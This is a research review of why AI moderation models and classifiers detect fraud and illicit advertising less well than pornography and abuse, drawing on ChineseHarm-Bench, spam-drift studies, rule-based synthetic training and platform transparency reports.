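Disguising an offer can help a seller reach more customers, even if some readers don't understand it. Suppose everyone understands a plain offer, but the platform removes it 90% of the time, so it reaches 10% of readers. If only half of readers understand a disguised version, but the platform removes it just 20% of the time, it reaches 40%.

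Researchers made similar arguments about spam more than twenty years ago. In 2003 Tom Fawcett objected to treating spam filtering as a fixed classification problem, because real spam changes and spammers respond to filters. A year later Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled filtering as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest change that gets a message through. They warned that a classifier can deteriorate quickly once in use.

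The changes take three forms, each of which tests a model differently. Disguised spelling alters how a word looks but keeps its meaning, for example by using a similar-sounding word or an emoji. Trade jargon gives an innocent word a meaning that insiders know. In the gambling rules for ChineseHarm-Bench, for example, "Minesweeper" is a betting game played with cash gifts on WeChat. A new scheme changes the story, for example from a lottery prize to a parcel fee.

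Scammers probably rely less on odd spelling than sellers of illicit goods do. A seller's regular customers can learn a code, but a scammer often writes to strangers while posing as a bank or courier, and odd spelling makes the imitation less convincing.

The prompts in ChiSafe-PAS, a Chinese dataset for testing chatbots, are consistent with this. Of its 1,897 prompts, 499 concern fraud and 501 concern drugs or other illicit trade (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026, *Beyond English and Evasion*). The drug prompts mostly use metaphor and hints. The fraud prompts more often use a hedging tone and vague references to things like an "internal channel", sometimes combined with altered spelling and slang.

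One student with a good knowledge of Chinese online communities wrote all the prompts, so they reflect one person's idea of how people disguise their intentions. The researchers haven't yet tested any models on them, so there are no results to show whether disguise lowers scores. The dataset would also test drugs and fraud unevenly, because refusal is the correct response to every drug prompt but not to every fraud prompt. A chatbot that refused everything would score 100% on the drug prompts but get 196 of the 499 fraud prompts wrong.

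### What disguised training examples added

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether training on disguised text helps. They had GPT-4o write 3,000 training examples for each category in ChineseHarm-Bench. In one version, some of the violations used romanised spellings, similar-sounding words, lookalike characters or emoji in place of sensitive words. The other version had no disguises. They trained five small models (BERT and four sizes of Qwen2.5) on each version and tested them on the benchmark's real texts.

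These are the average F1 scores, calculated from the published results for the five models:

| Category | Trained without disguises | Trained with disguises | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 0.744 | 0.778 | +0.034 |
| Pornography | 0.658 | 0.684 | +0.026 |
| Illicit advertising | 0.698 | 0.722 | +0.024 |
| Fraud | 0.684 | 0.694 | +0.010 |
| Abuse | 0.766 | 0.764 | −0.002 |
| Non-violation | 0.706 | 0.780 | +0.074 |

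Fraud and illicit advertising should have gained the most if disguise were the main reason for their low scores, but fraud gained less than gambling or pornography. All of the gain for illicit advertising came from the smallest Qwen model, which rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while the average for the other four models did not change. Differences this small could also come from chance.

The largest gain was on permitted texts, which contain no disguises. This may be because the models stopped labeling some violations as harmless. That would raise the non-violation score noticeably but the scores for the five kinds of violation only slightly.

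Models trained without disguised examples averaged 0.69 across fraud and illicit advertising and 0.71 across pornography and abuse, so most of the gap closed without training on disguises.

This test is seriously limited because GPT-4o invented the disguises. Zaghouani and colleagues argue that language models struggle to produce realistic Chinese disguises. If they are right, training on genuine ones might help more. The test also covers only altered words, so it didn't isolate the effect of jargon or new schemes.

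Liu and colleagues also don't report how many of the benchmark's real scams are disguised. Someone could mark the disguised texts in each category to count them, then score them separately from the plain ones to measure how much disguise matters.

The annotators' rules for gambling, pornography and abuse all mention altered or coded wording. The rules for fraud and illicit advertising do not, but those for illicit advertising list a lot of trade vocabulary. This is only a rough guide, but it makes jargon a more plausible cause of the low scores for illicit advertising than disguised spelling. Jargon would also help explain why adding the rules to the prompt raised scores for illicit advertising more than for fraud.

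### Insults and spam in disguise

People disguise abuse too. Liu and colleagues give the example of an insult that replaces "mother" with a similar-sounding word. Models still score well on the benchmark's abuse category, so disguised texts in a category don't by themselves produce a low score.

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much disguised wording reduces models' ability to detect offensive language. They took 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, and made two altered copies of the set, one replacing words with similar-sounding ones and the other replacing them with emoji. They aimed to replace about 30% of each sentence, because heavier changes made the sentences hard for people to understand. They then asked models whether each sentence was offensive.

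Disguised wording can defeat a keyword list almost completely and still leave a language model with most of its ability. With a Chinese prompt, GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.796 on the original sentences to 0.727 on versions with similar-sounding words and 0.754 on versions with emoji. With an English prompt, emoji lowered the score more, from 0.764 to 0.621. The score for a simple list of swear words fell from 0.300 to 0.003 on the similar-sounding version.

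Xiao and colleagues also tried adding the pronunciation of each sentence to GPT-4o's Chinese prompt. The model's score rose from 0.727 to 0.741 on sentences disguised with similar-sounding words, but fell from 0.796 to 0.763 on the original sentences.

On ChineseHarm-Bench, the eight large prompted models scored 0.32 lower on fraud than on abuse. Even if disguised wording lowered fraud scores by 0.07 and had no effect on abuse scores, it would explain less than a quarter of that difference. The comparison is rough because models answer yes or no in one test and choose a category in the other, but assuming that disguise affects only fraud is extreme and favours disguise as an explanation.

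Tests on English text messages also suggest that language models cope fairly well with disguised wording. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) compared several models on ordinary spam and on copies with altered spelling, spacing or symbols. Without extra training, GPT-4 caught 98.7% of the original spam and at least as much of every altered version. DeepSeek caught 89.3% of the original spam and 81.6% of the altered version it handled worst. The test contained only spam, so it couldn't show whether the models also flagged honest messages.

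No test cited here disguises scams and insults in the same way and compares how much harder each becomes to detect. *ChineseSafe* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes 11,021 texts with altered words, but groups them by type of disguise rather than type of violation. It also excludes sentences made up entirely of altered words because their meaning was unclear, so the hardest cases are missing. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) still describes the effect of disguised Chinese wording on automated safety judges as underexplored.

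### Old training data and new scams

Drift is change over time in what violations look like, and it makes old training and test data less representative. The simplest way to study it is to train a model on older messages and test it on newer ones.

*SpaLLM-Guard* trained five older types of classifier on a public collection of text messages from about 2011, then tested them on spam that people reported between 2020 and 2023. The classifiers caught between 95% and nearly 100% of the spam in held-out messages from the old collection, but only 7% to 29% of the newer spam. They still recognised at least 98% of the honest messages, so nearly all of the decline came from missed spam. Two of the five have identical results in every column, which may be a copying error, but the other three declined just as much.

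Mixtral, a larger language model, performed much better. After fine-tuning on the same old collection, it caught 81% of the newer spam and flagged only 0.3% of honest messages. With five recent spam messages added to its prompt, it caught 93%. Mixtral dates from late 2023, so its general training may have included text about the newer scams, an advantage the small classifiers didn't have.

The two collections came from different sources as well as different times, and a change of source can cause a large drop by itself, as it may have done for the BERT classifier that Topcuoglu and colleagues tested. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) has the same problem in its comparison of vocabulary. Typical words in the 2011 collection include "prize", "cash" and "nokia", while messages from 2024 more often imitate the postal service or the tax authority. But the 2011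 collection is British and the 2024 one is American, so some of the difference is between countries rather than years.

Recent training data seems to prevent much of the decline. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on messages from 2012 to 2024 and tested it on a separate collection of 913 scam texts published in 2024. It caught 910. Because the years overlap, the test doesn't show how well BERT would detect later scams. Most of the test texts also had a fairly similar message in the training data. The researchers counted 61 that didn't, and BERT caught at least 58 of them, since it missed only three texts in total.

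Results on other kinds of scam are mixed:

- *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites a drop of up to 40 percentage points in accuracy when older methods, trained on old email collections, met phishing and honest emails written by a language model. That is a change of author as well as of period.
- *PP3D* (2025) tested an image-based detector on manipulative web pages that its developers collected well after the training data. It caught 97.8% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%.

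A cleaner test would take all its data from one source and split it by date. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026) has a suitable dataset of 43,741 timestamped text messages, but leaves a date-ordered comparison of its models to future work.

### Abuse changes too

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) ran this cleaner test for abuse in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, splitting five datasets in two ways. A random split mixes old and new posts in both the training and test data. A chronological split trains on the oldest 70% of posts and tests on the newest 15%. If abuse changes over time, models should score lower on the chronological split.

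| Dataset | Period | Macro-F1, random split | Macro-F1, chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Italian hate speech | 26 months | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Chinese sexism | 8 years | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Spanish hate speech | 10 months | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| English abuse | 10 days | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The scores are for fine-tuned BERT models or a close relative, RoBERTa. They fall by 0.17 on the English sexism and racism data, a large drop for less than three years, but hardly fall on the Chinese data over eight years. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Chinese data may be more stable because they cover only sexism, though language and collection methods could matter too.

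By contrast, a prompted model with 30 billion parameters scored higher on the newest posts in the English sexism and racism data (0.71) than on the random test posts (0.64). The trained model therefore did worse on the newest posts because they differed from those it had learned from, not because they were harder in themselves.

In *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), a prompted model, GPT-4o, appeared to do worse on newer Reddit posts. Its F1 for the hateful category fell from 0.76 for posts from 2017 to 0.60 for those from 2022. But hateful posts also became rarer in the sample, falling from about half of the posts to about 30%, judging by the published scores.

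The same scores imply that GPT-4o found about 80% of the hateful posts in both years. It wrongly flagged about 30% of the other posts in 2017 and about 36% in 2022. Even if neither rate had changed, the smaller share of hateful posts in 2022 would have reduced F1 to about 0.64, so it accounts for most of the apparent drift.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence that new language causes problems for models. They replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage, keeping the meaning the same. GPT-4o changed its judgement of whether the sentence was hateful 9.4% of the time.

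*HALTT* (2026) cites other research in which the performance of hate speech classifiers drops sharply on data far from their training period. None of these studies covers sexual content, so they can't show whether pornography changes less over time than fraud does.

### Can drift cause a gap in a fixed benchmark?

ChineseHarm-Bench is a single collection of undated texts, and every model is tested on the same scams and insults. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show drift, however researchers divide it.

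Drift could still lower the fraud score indirectly. Insults may stay in use for decades while schemes and trade terms change more quickly, so the benchmark's scams might be less familiar to a model than its insults. The spam studies show larger declines than the abuse studies, but they cover longer periods and use different measures, and in most of them the older and newer data come from different sources.

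The worst declines also occurred in small classifiers trained only on old examples. The gap on ChineseHarm-Bench is in large prompted models, which were not trained this way. The age of the scams can hardly explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored so much lower on them than Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from about the same period.

The evidence therefore supports drift as a cause of decline after deployment, but doesn't show that it contributes to the gap. The platform that supplied the texts could settle the question by dating each one. Researchers could then compare a model's scores on texts from before and after its training data ends. If the scores fell for fraud and illicit advertising but held steady for abuse and pornography, faster drift would explain part of the gap.

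## How much of the gap do written rules and training close?

On ChineseHarm-Bench, adding written rules to the prompt closed about two-fifths of the gap in the eight large models. Fine-tuning small models on examples written from those rules closed nearly all of it. Some of this gain may not carry over to other platforms, because the annotators wrote the rules while reading texts that later became the test. But models trained on other companies' records and on Korean police data also got much better at recognising illegal content and scams.

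### Does the system have a category for fraud?

A moderation system can label a post as fraud only if it has a category for fraud. Azure Content Safety has no such category, so it scored zero on financial crime.

Llama Guard 4 covers fraud, but not as a separate category. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fraud, scams and money laundering under "Non-Violent Crimes", together with burglary, vandalism and drug crimes. A platform that receives this label can't tell from it whether the content is a scam or an advertisement for drugs.

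The category's description is also about what a chatbot should not write, such as text that enables or encourages a crime. Like the Polish classifiers' definition of crime, it may not cover the messages that scammers send. The wording fits the intended use stated in NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, filtering the inputs and outputs of language model applications.

Developers can rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions, so a platform could add its own definition of a scam. But this may not be enough, since an earlier version did poorly on Bluesky posts even with Bluesky's full policy in its prompt.

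Broad headings can also make it unclear what a system covers. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese guardrail model, sorts risks into 31 narrow categories under five headings, including "Commercial Violations and Non-compliance". That heading could cover anything from scams to stolen trade secrets, so a platform would need to check the narrow categories before relying on the model to detect fraud.

### Adding rules to the prompt

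All eight large models tested on ChineseHarm-Bench had a fraud category, but at first they had only its name. Liu and colleagues then ran them again with the annotators' rules for every violation in the prompt. These are the average F1 scores, with the changes calculated before rounding:

| Category | Without rules | With rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit advertising | 0.49 | 0.68 | +0.19 |
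| Gambling | 0.69 | 0.85 | +0.17 |
| Fraud | 0.46 | 0.55 | +0.09 |
| Pornography | 0.72 | 0.75 | +0.04 |
| Non-violation | 0.71 | 0.74 | +0.03 |
| Abuse | 0.78 | 0.78 | +0.01 |

A few paragraphs of explanation fixed much of the problem with illicit advertising. The gap between pornography and abuse on one side and fraud and illicit advertising on the other shrank from 0.27 to 0.15. Most of the improvement was in illicit advertising, where every model's score rose. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both reached 0.75, the same as their scores on pornography.

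The rules improved fraud scores less, and mainly helped the two models that had been using the fraud label least successfully. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 0.26 to 0.57 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.11 to 0.36, while the other six models gained only 0.02 on average. Sonnet's score was still very low, so an unclear label can't be its only problem.

Without rules, it was unclear whether fraud or illicit advertising was harder to moderate. With rules, fraud had the lowest score of the five violations for seven of the eight models. The exception was o3-mini, which still scored only 0.40 on illicit advertising.

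Rules can also make a model worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best F1 score on fraud without rules, 0.63, but fell to 0.51 with them, too large a drop to be chance on 1,000 scams. Its score on illicit advertising rose from 0.52 to 0.69 at the same time. Job and loan offers can fit the rules for either category, so the model may have relabeled some scams as illicit advertising. It may also have treated the four fraud rules as a complete list and failed to flag scams that matched none of them. The published scores don't show which happened.

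With rules, the smaller 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 0.38 to 0.58 on fraud, but fell from 0.36 to 0.10 on illicit advertising and from 0.58 to 0.46 on abuse. Liu and colleagues conclude that rules consistently help models with more than a billion parameters. That may be true of the average across categories, but a platform that looked only at the average would miss the sharp drop on illicit advertising.

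### Teaching the rules with invented examples

The rules had a much larger effect on fraud when Liu and colleagues used them to create the GPT-4o examples for training small models. The method had six steps:

1. The researchers listed features that a post could have. These included the author's age, sex, occupation and education, the platform, the length of the text, whether it used the first, second or third person, and any method of disguise.
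2. For each example, they picked a combination of these features, a category and one of its rules. A combination might be a driver aged 45 to 54 with a secondary education, writing about 30 characters on WeChat in the second person and breaking the rule on free gifts.
3. They put the combination into a prompt that asked GPT-4o to imitate how such a person would write.
4. They removed duplicates and refusals. A keyword list identified the refusals, with entries such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot create".
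5. They drew 3,000 examples at random from each category, including permitted text, for a total of 18,000.
6. They fine-tuned small models to read the rules and an example, then answer with the name of its category.

The training adjusts the model's weights $\phi$ to minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\phi(c_i \mid R, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $c_i$ is the name of its category, $R$ is the rules and $N$ is the number of examples. The loss is small when the model gives the correct category a high probability.

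The keyword list may have removed some useful scam examples along with the refusals. It includes the Chinese word for "lawful", which a fake lender might well use to reassure a victim.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write examples without seeing the rules. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's F1 scores before training and after training on each set of examples. The model had the rules in its prompt in all three tests, so the last two columns differ only in how GPT-4o wrote the training examples.

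| Category | Prompted, no training | Trained on examples written without rules | Trained on examples written from rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Illicit advertising | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Gambling | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Pornography | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Abuse | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Non-violation | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Examples that GPT-4o wrote without rules raised the abuse score by 0.24 but barely changed the fraud score, which doubled with the rules. GPT-4o could evidently write realistic insults for a Chinese platform, but the scams it invented from the category name alone were little help in recognising real ones.

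Writing the examples from rules also raised the other small models' fraud scores by 0.19 to 0.35, and their pornography scores by no more than 0.10.

The trained Qwen model scored higher on fraud than its teacher, GPT-4o, which scored 0.60 with the rules in its prompt. But Qwen scored 0.05 lower than GPT-4o on pornography and 0.07 lower on abuse, so the gap closed partly because the small model was weaker on the easier categories.

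Fraud's lead over pornography in Qwen2.5-7B is also less secure than it looks. Liu and colleagues trained the model on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 examples per category, and it scored 0.62, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.70 on fraud. With 1,000 examples it scored 0.73 on pornography, so fraud still scored lower, as it usually does. The 0.75 is the best of the four fraud scores, and the researchers compared the four on the benchmark itself, which tends to favour a lucky result.

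The choice of teacher mattered less. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the examples instead, the same model scored 0.76 on fraud, 0.74 on illicit advertising, 0.73 on pornography and 0.80 on abuse.

### Rules written from the test texts

The main objection to these results is that the test texts came from the same candidates that the annotators used to develop the rules. The annotators extended the rules whenever a genuine violation matched none of them.

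Every violation in the test should therefore match at least one rule, but a new scheme on a live platform may match none. The benchmark measures how well rules work in the best case, when they are completely up to date.

Some rules also contain details that probably came from the test texts. The gambling rules name particular games and websites, and mention web addresses ending in ".top" and ".vip". Gambling scores also gained the most from rule-based examples, rising from 0.35 to 0.82 in Qwen2.5-7B. The fraud rules mostly describe schemes, so a model can't match them to the test by looking for a brand name, but they still indicate which schemes the test contains.

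This is less serious than training on the test texts themselves, which Liu and colleagues did not do. Part of the gain is also legitimate, because a moderator can't apply a label without knowing what the platform means by it. The published results don't show how much of the gain comes from this general knowledge and how much comes from details that help only on this test.

Researchers could separate the two by having annotators write rules from half of the candidates and then testing models on the other half. Splitting the candidates by date would make the test harder and more realistic. The objection would be much weaker if the fraud score stayed near 0.75 on scams that appeared after the annotators finished the rules.

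### Labelled examples in the prompt

A platform without a detailed set of rules can put labelled examples in the prompt instead. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, tested this on illicit promotions from Twitter and search engines, across 12 categories including drugs, gambling, pornography and fraud. About two-thirds of the texts in their dataset for assigning categories are in Chinese.

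With well-chosen prompts, models matched fine-tuned ones using 22 times fewer labelled examples. Most models needed only 16 to 32 examples to learn to tell whether a text was illicit, and more examples helped little. Identifying the category of violation was harder, and scores were still rising at 128 examples. This supports the idea that much of the difficulty comes from telling categories apart.

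The wording of the labels mattered too. Without descriptive labels, the models flagged 42% of harmless texts instead of 8%.

Wu and colleagues also removed all examples of one category at a time. For more than half of the categories, performance fell by less than 6%, so examples of some illicit trades can help a model recognise others. This would be useful when a new trade appears, but the result doesn't show that the same approach works for scams sent as private messages. The fraud examples came only from search engines, while most other categories came from both sources, so a model could have used the style of search-engine spam as a clue.

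### Training on a platform's own records

Results from Hello Group, a Chinese social media company, show the gap closing, and they don't rely on ChineseHarm-Bench's rules or test. *Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 2 billion parameters that the company built to moderate images and text. The company first trained it on general material. Mid-training then included 646,000 moderation examples and another 257,000 examples of disguised spam. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed.

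They tested the model on 5,881 items that people had reviewed. For each category, the model had to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an item was an advertisement. The table shows the share of each category that it found:

| Category | After general training | After mid-training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| Pornography | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| High-risk | 41% | 98% | 98% |
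| Illegal | 30% | 98% | 92% |
| Vulgar | 38% | 72% | 79% |

Before it learned from moderation examples, the model found 82% of the pornography but only 30% of the illegal content. After mid-training, the two rates differed by less than one percentage point. Vulgar content had become the hardest category, possibly because the model had to judge how crude something was rather than whether it was sexual.

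The 99% figure for advertising is weak evidence about illicit advertising, because Zhang and colleagues count anything whose main purpose is commercial promotion, recruitment or marketing as an advertisement, including legal offers. Recognising a sales pitch is much easier than deciding whether someone may lawfully sell the product. The "Illegal" category is the closer match, but it may include more than fraud and illicit goods.

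These figures also measure only recall, so they leave out false alarms. The final model recognised 99.95% of permitted items as "normal", but it answered a separate question for each category, so the figure doesn't show how often it would call the same items illegal or vulgar. A single run on the test's 893 permitted items couldn't produce 99.95%, because one mistake would give 99.89% and none would give 100%. The figure may be an average of several runs or come from a slightly different set of items.

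More training didn't improve recall in every category. After the final training stages, which focused partly on reading disguised spam in images, the model's recall rose on vulgar content but fell from 98% to 92% on illegal content.

### Training on police records

Fine-tuning also works when the task is limited to scams. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Korean police data, including 14,030 real phone-scam conversations and 24,947 scam text messages reported by victims. They compared these models with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received no examples or extra training.

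In the first test, models had to tell scam conversations from harmless ones. This is more demanding than a comparison between scams and everyday chat, because the harmless conversations included financial consultations and simulated calls from real police investigators. Scammers often pretend to be both. The results are:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless conversations flagged (of 1,426) |
|---|---|---|
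| SOLAR 10.7B, fine-tuned | 99% | 4 |
| EEVE 10.8B, fine-tuned | 99% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 351 |

GPT-4o was accurate with prompting alone, so prompted models don't always do badly on fraud. In this test, it could read a whole conversation and only had to decide whether the conversation was a scam. Training helped more with false alarms. Gemini flagged a quarter of the harmless conversations, while the two best small models flagged almost none after training.

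However, the harmless conversations and the scams came from different sources. The trained models may have learned to recognise not only fraud but also police transcripts, so 99% could be too optimistic for new calls. Smaller models were also less accurate. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right 86% of the time, well below GPT-4o, and one with a billion parameters only 63%.

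In the second test, models sorted scam messages into seven types. Every message was a scam, so the test measured only whether the model chose the right type. SOLAR had an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.76 for Gemini.

Two types of message account for most of GPT-4o's mistakes. It mislabelled 327 of the 501 messages about overseas payments and all 50 in a type called "voice spam". Gemini also got all 50 wrong, while SOLAR got every one right after training. GPT-4o and Gemini probably couldn't tell from the name "voice spam" what the police meant by it, since two strong models are unlikely to get every message wrong just because the messages are hard to understand. Models may have misunderstood the name "black-industry advertising" on ChineseHarm-Bench in much the same way.

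Kim and colleagues say in their abstract that the small models beat the commercial ones on all nine tasks, but they count six wins in the main text. The commercial models did better on tasks such as summarising emergency calls, where GPT-4o scored 0.89 and the best small model 0.62. Training on scams made the small models good at detecting and naming them, but not better than large models at everything a fraud investigator needs.

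### Training for advertisements and new rules

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, tested how much written rules add to training on advertisements. In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image-capable version of Qwen2.5 on the platform's short video advertisements. Violations in these advertisements include exaggerated income claims, misleading marketing and illegal content.

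One version of the model learned from explanations and correct answers. A second version had an extra term in the loss that also encouraged it to use words from the relevant rule, such as "false marketing", in its reasoning. With 5,000 training examples for each version, the extra term raised precision from 0.78 to 0.88 and recall from 0.84 to 0.85, so it mostly reduced false alarms. The second version's F1 of 0.867 equalled that of a model trained on 13,000 examples without the term, so in this test the term improved F1 about as much as 8,000 additional examples did.

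Yang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct labels and for reasoning that another model judged to follow the rules. F1 rose from 0.680 for the untrained model to 0.969. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two different figures for the untrained model's recall on violating advertisements, 0.576 and 0.918. The share of compliant advertisements that the model recognised barely improved, from 76% before training to 78% after.

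Rules for advertisements also change, and a model's old training can then hinder it. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied five new policies on Tencent's advertising platform. One bans advertisements that use claims of "insider info" to attract investors, a common feature of investment scams. The older policies cover more than 50 categories, including pornography, hate speech, prohibited goods and exaggerated marketing.

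The problem for training is that the platform's old records label many "insider info" advertisements as compliant, because they were when someone reviewed them. ARGUS corrects these labels in three stages:

1. The model learns from a small set of advertisements labelled under the new policies, mixed with about 40% of the old records.
2. The model then argues that an old advertisement breaks a new policy, while a second model argues that it doesn't. A third model reads both arguments, the policy and similar labelled cases, and decides. The first model gets a reward for agreeing with this decision and for similar reasoning.
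3. The same process continues with advertisements that the model calls compliant but gives a fairly high probability of being violations.

The table compares ARGUS with other ways of using Qwen3-VL-8B, and with GPT-4o:

| Model | "Insider info": precision | "Insider info": recall | Older policies: precision | Older policies: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no training | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
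| Qwen, no training | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen, trained on old records only | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, trained on new policies only | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| ARGUS | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Training on old records made Qwen slightly worse at finding "insider info" advertisements. The model had learned what the platform used to prohibit rather than how to recognise misleading investment offers in general. Training only on the new policies fixed this but halved recall on the older ones, compared with training on old records. A platform that fine-tunes a model on the latest scam therefore has to retest it on everything else, including pornography and abuse.

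GPT-4o did only slightly better on the older policies than on "insider info", so a prompted model can evidently do poorly on a platform's policies in general. However, these averages don't show how it did on pornography or hate speech alone.

Ji and colleagues also tried ARGUS on a small share of live advertisements. Violations that got past the system fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, and the false positive rate fell slightly, from 0.35% to 0.32%. They don't report how much of the improvement came from investment offers.

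Conventional fine-tuning worked much less well when advertisers disguised their text or blurred their images. On the new policies, a model trained this way found 71% of normal violations but only 44% of disguised ones, fewer than the 47% GPT-4o found without fine-tuning. ARGUS declined less, from 84% to 78%.

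## What do platforms' own records show?

Facebook's figures for the European Union don't follow the order in ChineseHarm-Bench. In the first half of 2025, automated systems made 94% of the removals for nudity and 54% of those for fraud, but only 15% of those for bullying. Official reports also omit the share of all scams that a platform catches, a figure that would settle the question. A scam may stay up even after the software detects it, because a platform can choose to act only when it is nearly certain.

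### Removals and reversals on Facebook

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish moderation figures every six months. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025 and breaks down both removals and appeals by policy. These percentages are calculated from its counts for ordinary posts:

| Policy | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Restored, as a share of appeals | Restored, as a share of removals |
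|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1.6 million | 71% | 39% | 5.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 0.6 million | 54% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |

Facebook can remove a post automatically without understanding it. Its tools include limits on how fast an account can post and software that recognises copies of banned material. If thousands of people share the same pornographic video, that can lead to thousands of automatic removals, whereas each new insult has to be judged separately. The 94% is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would recognise a new pornographic post.

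Appeals come closer to measuring mistakes. Meta later reversed a larger share of its removals for fraud than for any other category, which fits the tests in which models flagged honest messages that looked like scams. But pornography resembles fraud more than abuse in how often appeals succeed. People who appealed over nudity won as often as those who appealed over fraud, while appeals over hateful conduct and bullying mostly failed.

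The reversals are only a rough measure. Some are for posts that Facebook removed in an earlier period, and Meta points out that not every restored post was removed by mistake. They also exclude honest users who don't appeal.

Automated systems made a larger share of the removals for illicit advertising than for fraud. On Marketplace, Facebook's section for classified advertisements, they made 86% of the removals for restricted goods but only 17% of those for fraud. Among paid advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the shares were 87% and 61%. One likely reason is that a listing usually shows the banned product but may not show signs of fraud.

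The number of posts Meta removes for fraud leaves out much of what the company does about scams, because Meta records some of that work under other categories. It removed about 450,000 advertisements under "Fraud and deception" and almost 2 million under "Unacceptable business practices", an advertising policy that also covers deceptive offers. It closed 320,000 Facebook accounts for fraud and 106 million for "account integrity", but did not say how many of the latter belonged to scammers.

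### Recall without categories

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required platforms to use a common template for these reports since July 2025. For each category of violation, a platform must state how many measures it took on its own initiative and how many followed purely automated detection. It must also report accuracy, precision and recall, but by language and by how the case arose, not by category. It reports appeals by type of restriction, such as removal or account suspension.

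The first reports in the new format came out by the end of February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that readers can now easily compare how many decisions platforms make about scams and fraud. The reports don't let readers compare how many of those decisions were wrong, and the template leaves out the breakdown of appeals by policy that Meta published in its own earlier format.

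*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the overall scores that eight platforms reported. YouTube reported that its automated systems had a recall of 0.0015 on users' content and 0.9996 on advertisements. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the systems catch almost every bad advertisement but almost no bad videos or comments.

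The scores themselves suggest another explanation. If accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ come from the same set of items, they determine the share of violations in that set:

$$\text{Share of violations} = \frac{1 - A}{1 + R/P - 2R}$$

The last column of this table applies the formula to five sets of scores:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
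| Facebook | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.520 | Under 0.01% |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.840 | 0.940 | 0.950 | Over 100%, which is impossible |

TikTok's recall apparently comes from a set in which nearly every item broke a rule, perhaps because its systems had already picked them out. Facebook's seems to come from a set much closer to everything people post. Snapchat's three scores can't all describe the same items. The scores therefore don't show that TikTok, with a recall of 0.938, misses fewer violations than Facebook, with 0.520, or that advertisements are easier to moderate, as YouTube's two scores might suggest.

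Even the simple counts can be unreliable. Platforms must also send a record of each restriction to a public EU database, so the totals there should match those in their own reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, while the database contained 170,000. For YouTube's advertisements, the two totals were within 2% of each other.

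### Found before anyone reported it

Companies often publish the share of violations they found before a user reported them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before any report. The trade news site Social Media Today puts TikTok's share at 96.3% for all the rule-breaking content TikTok removed.

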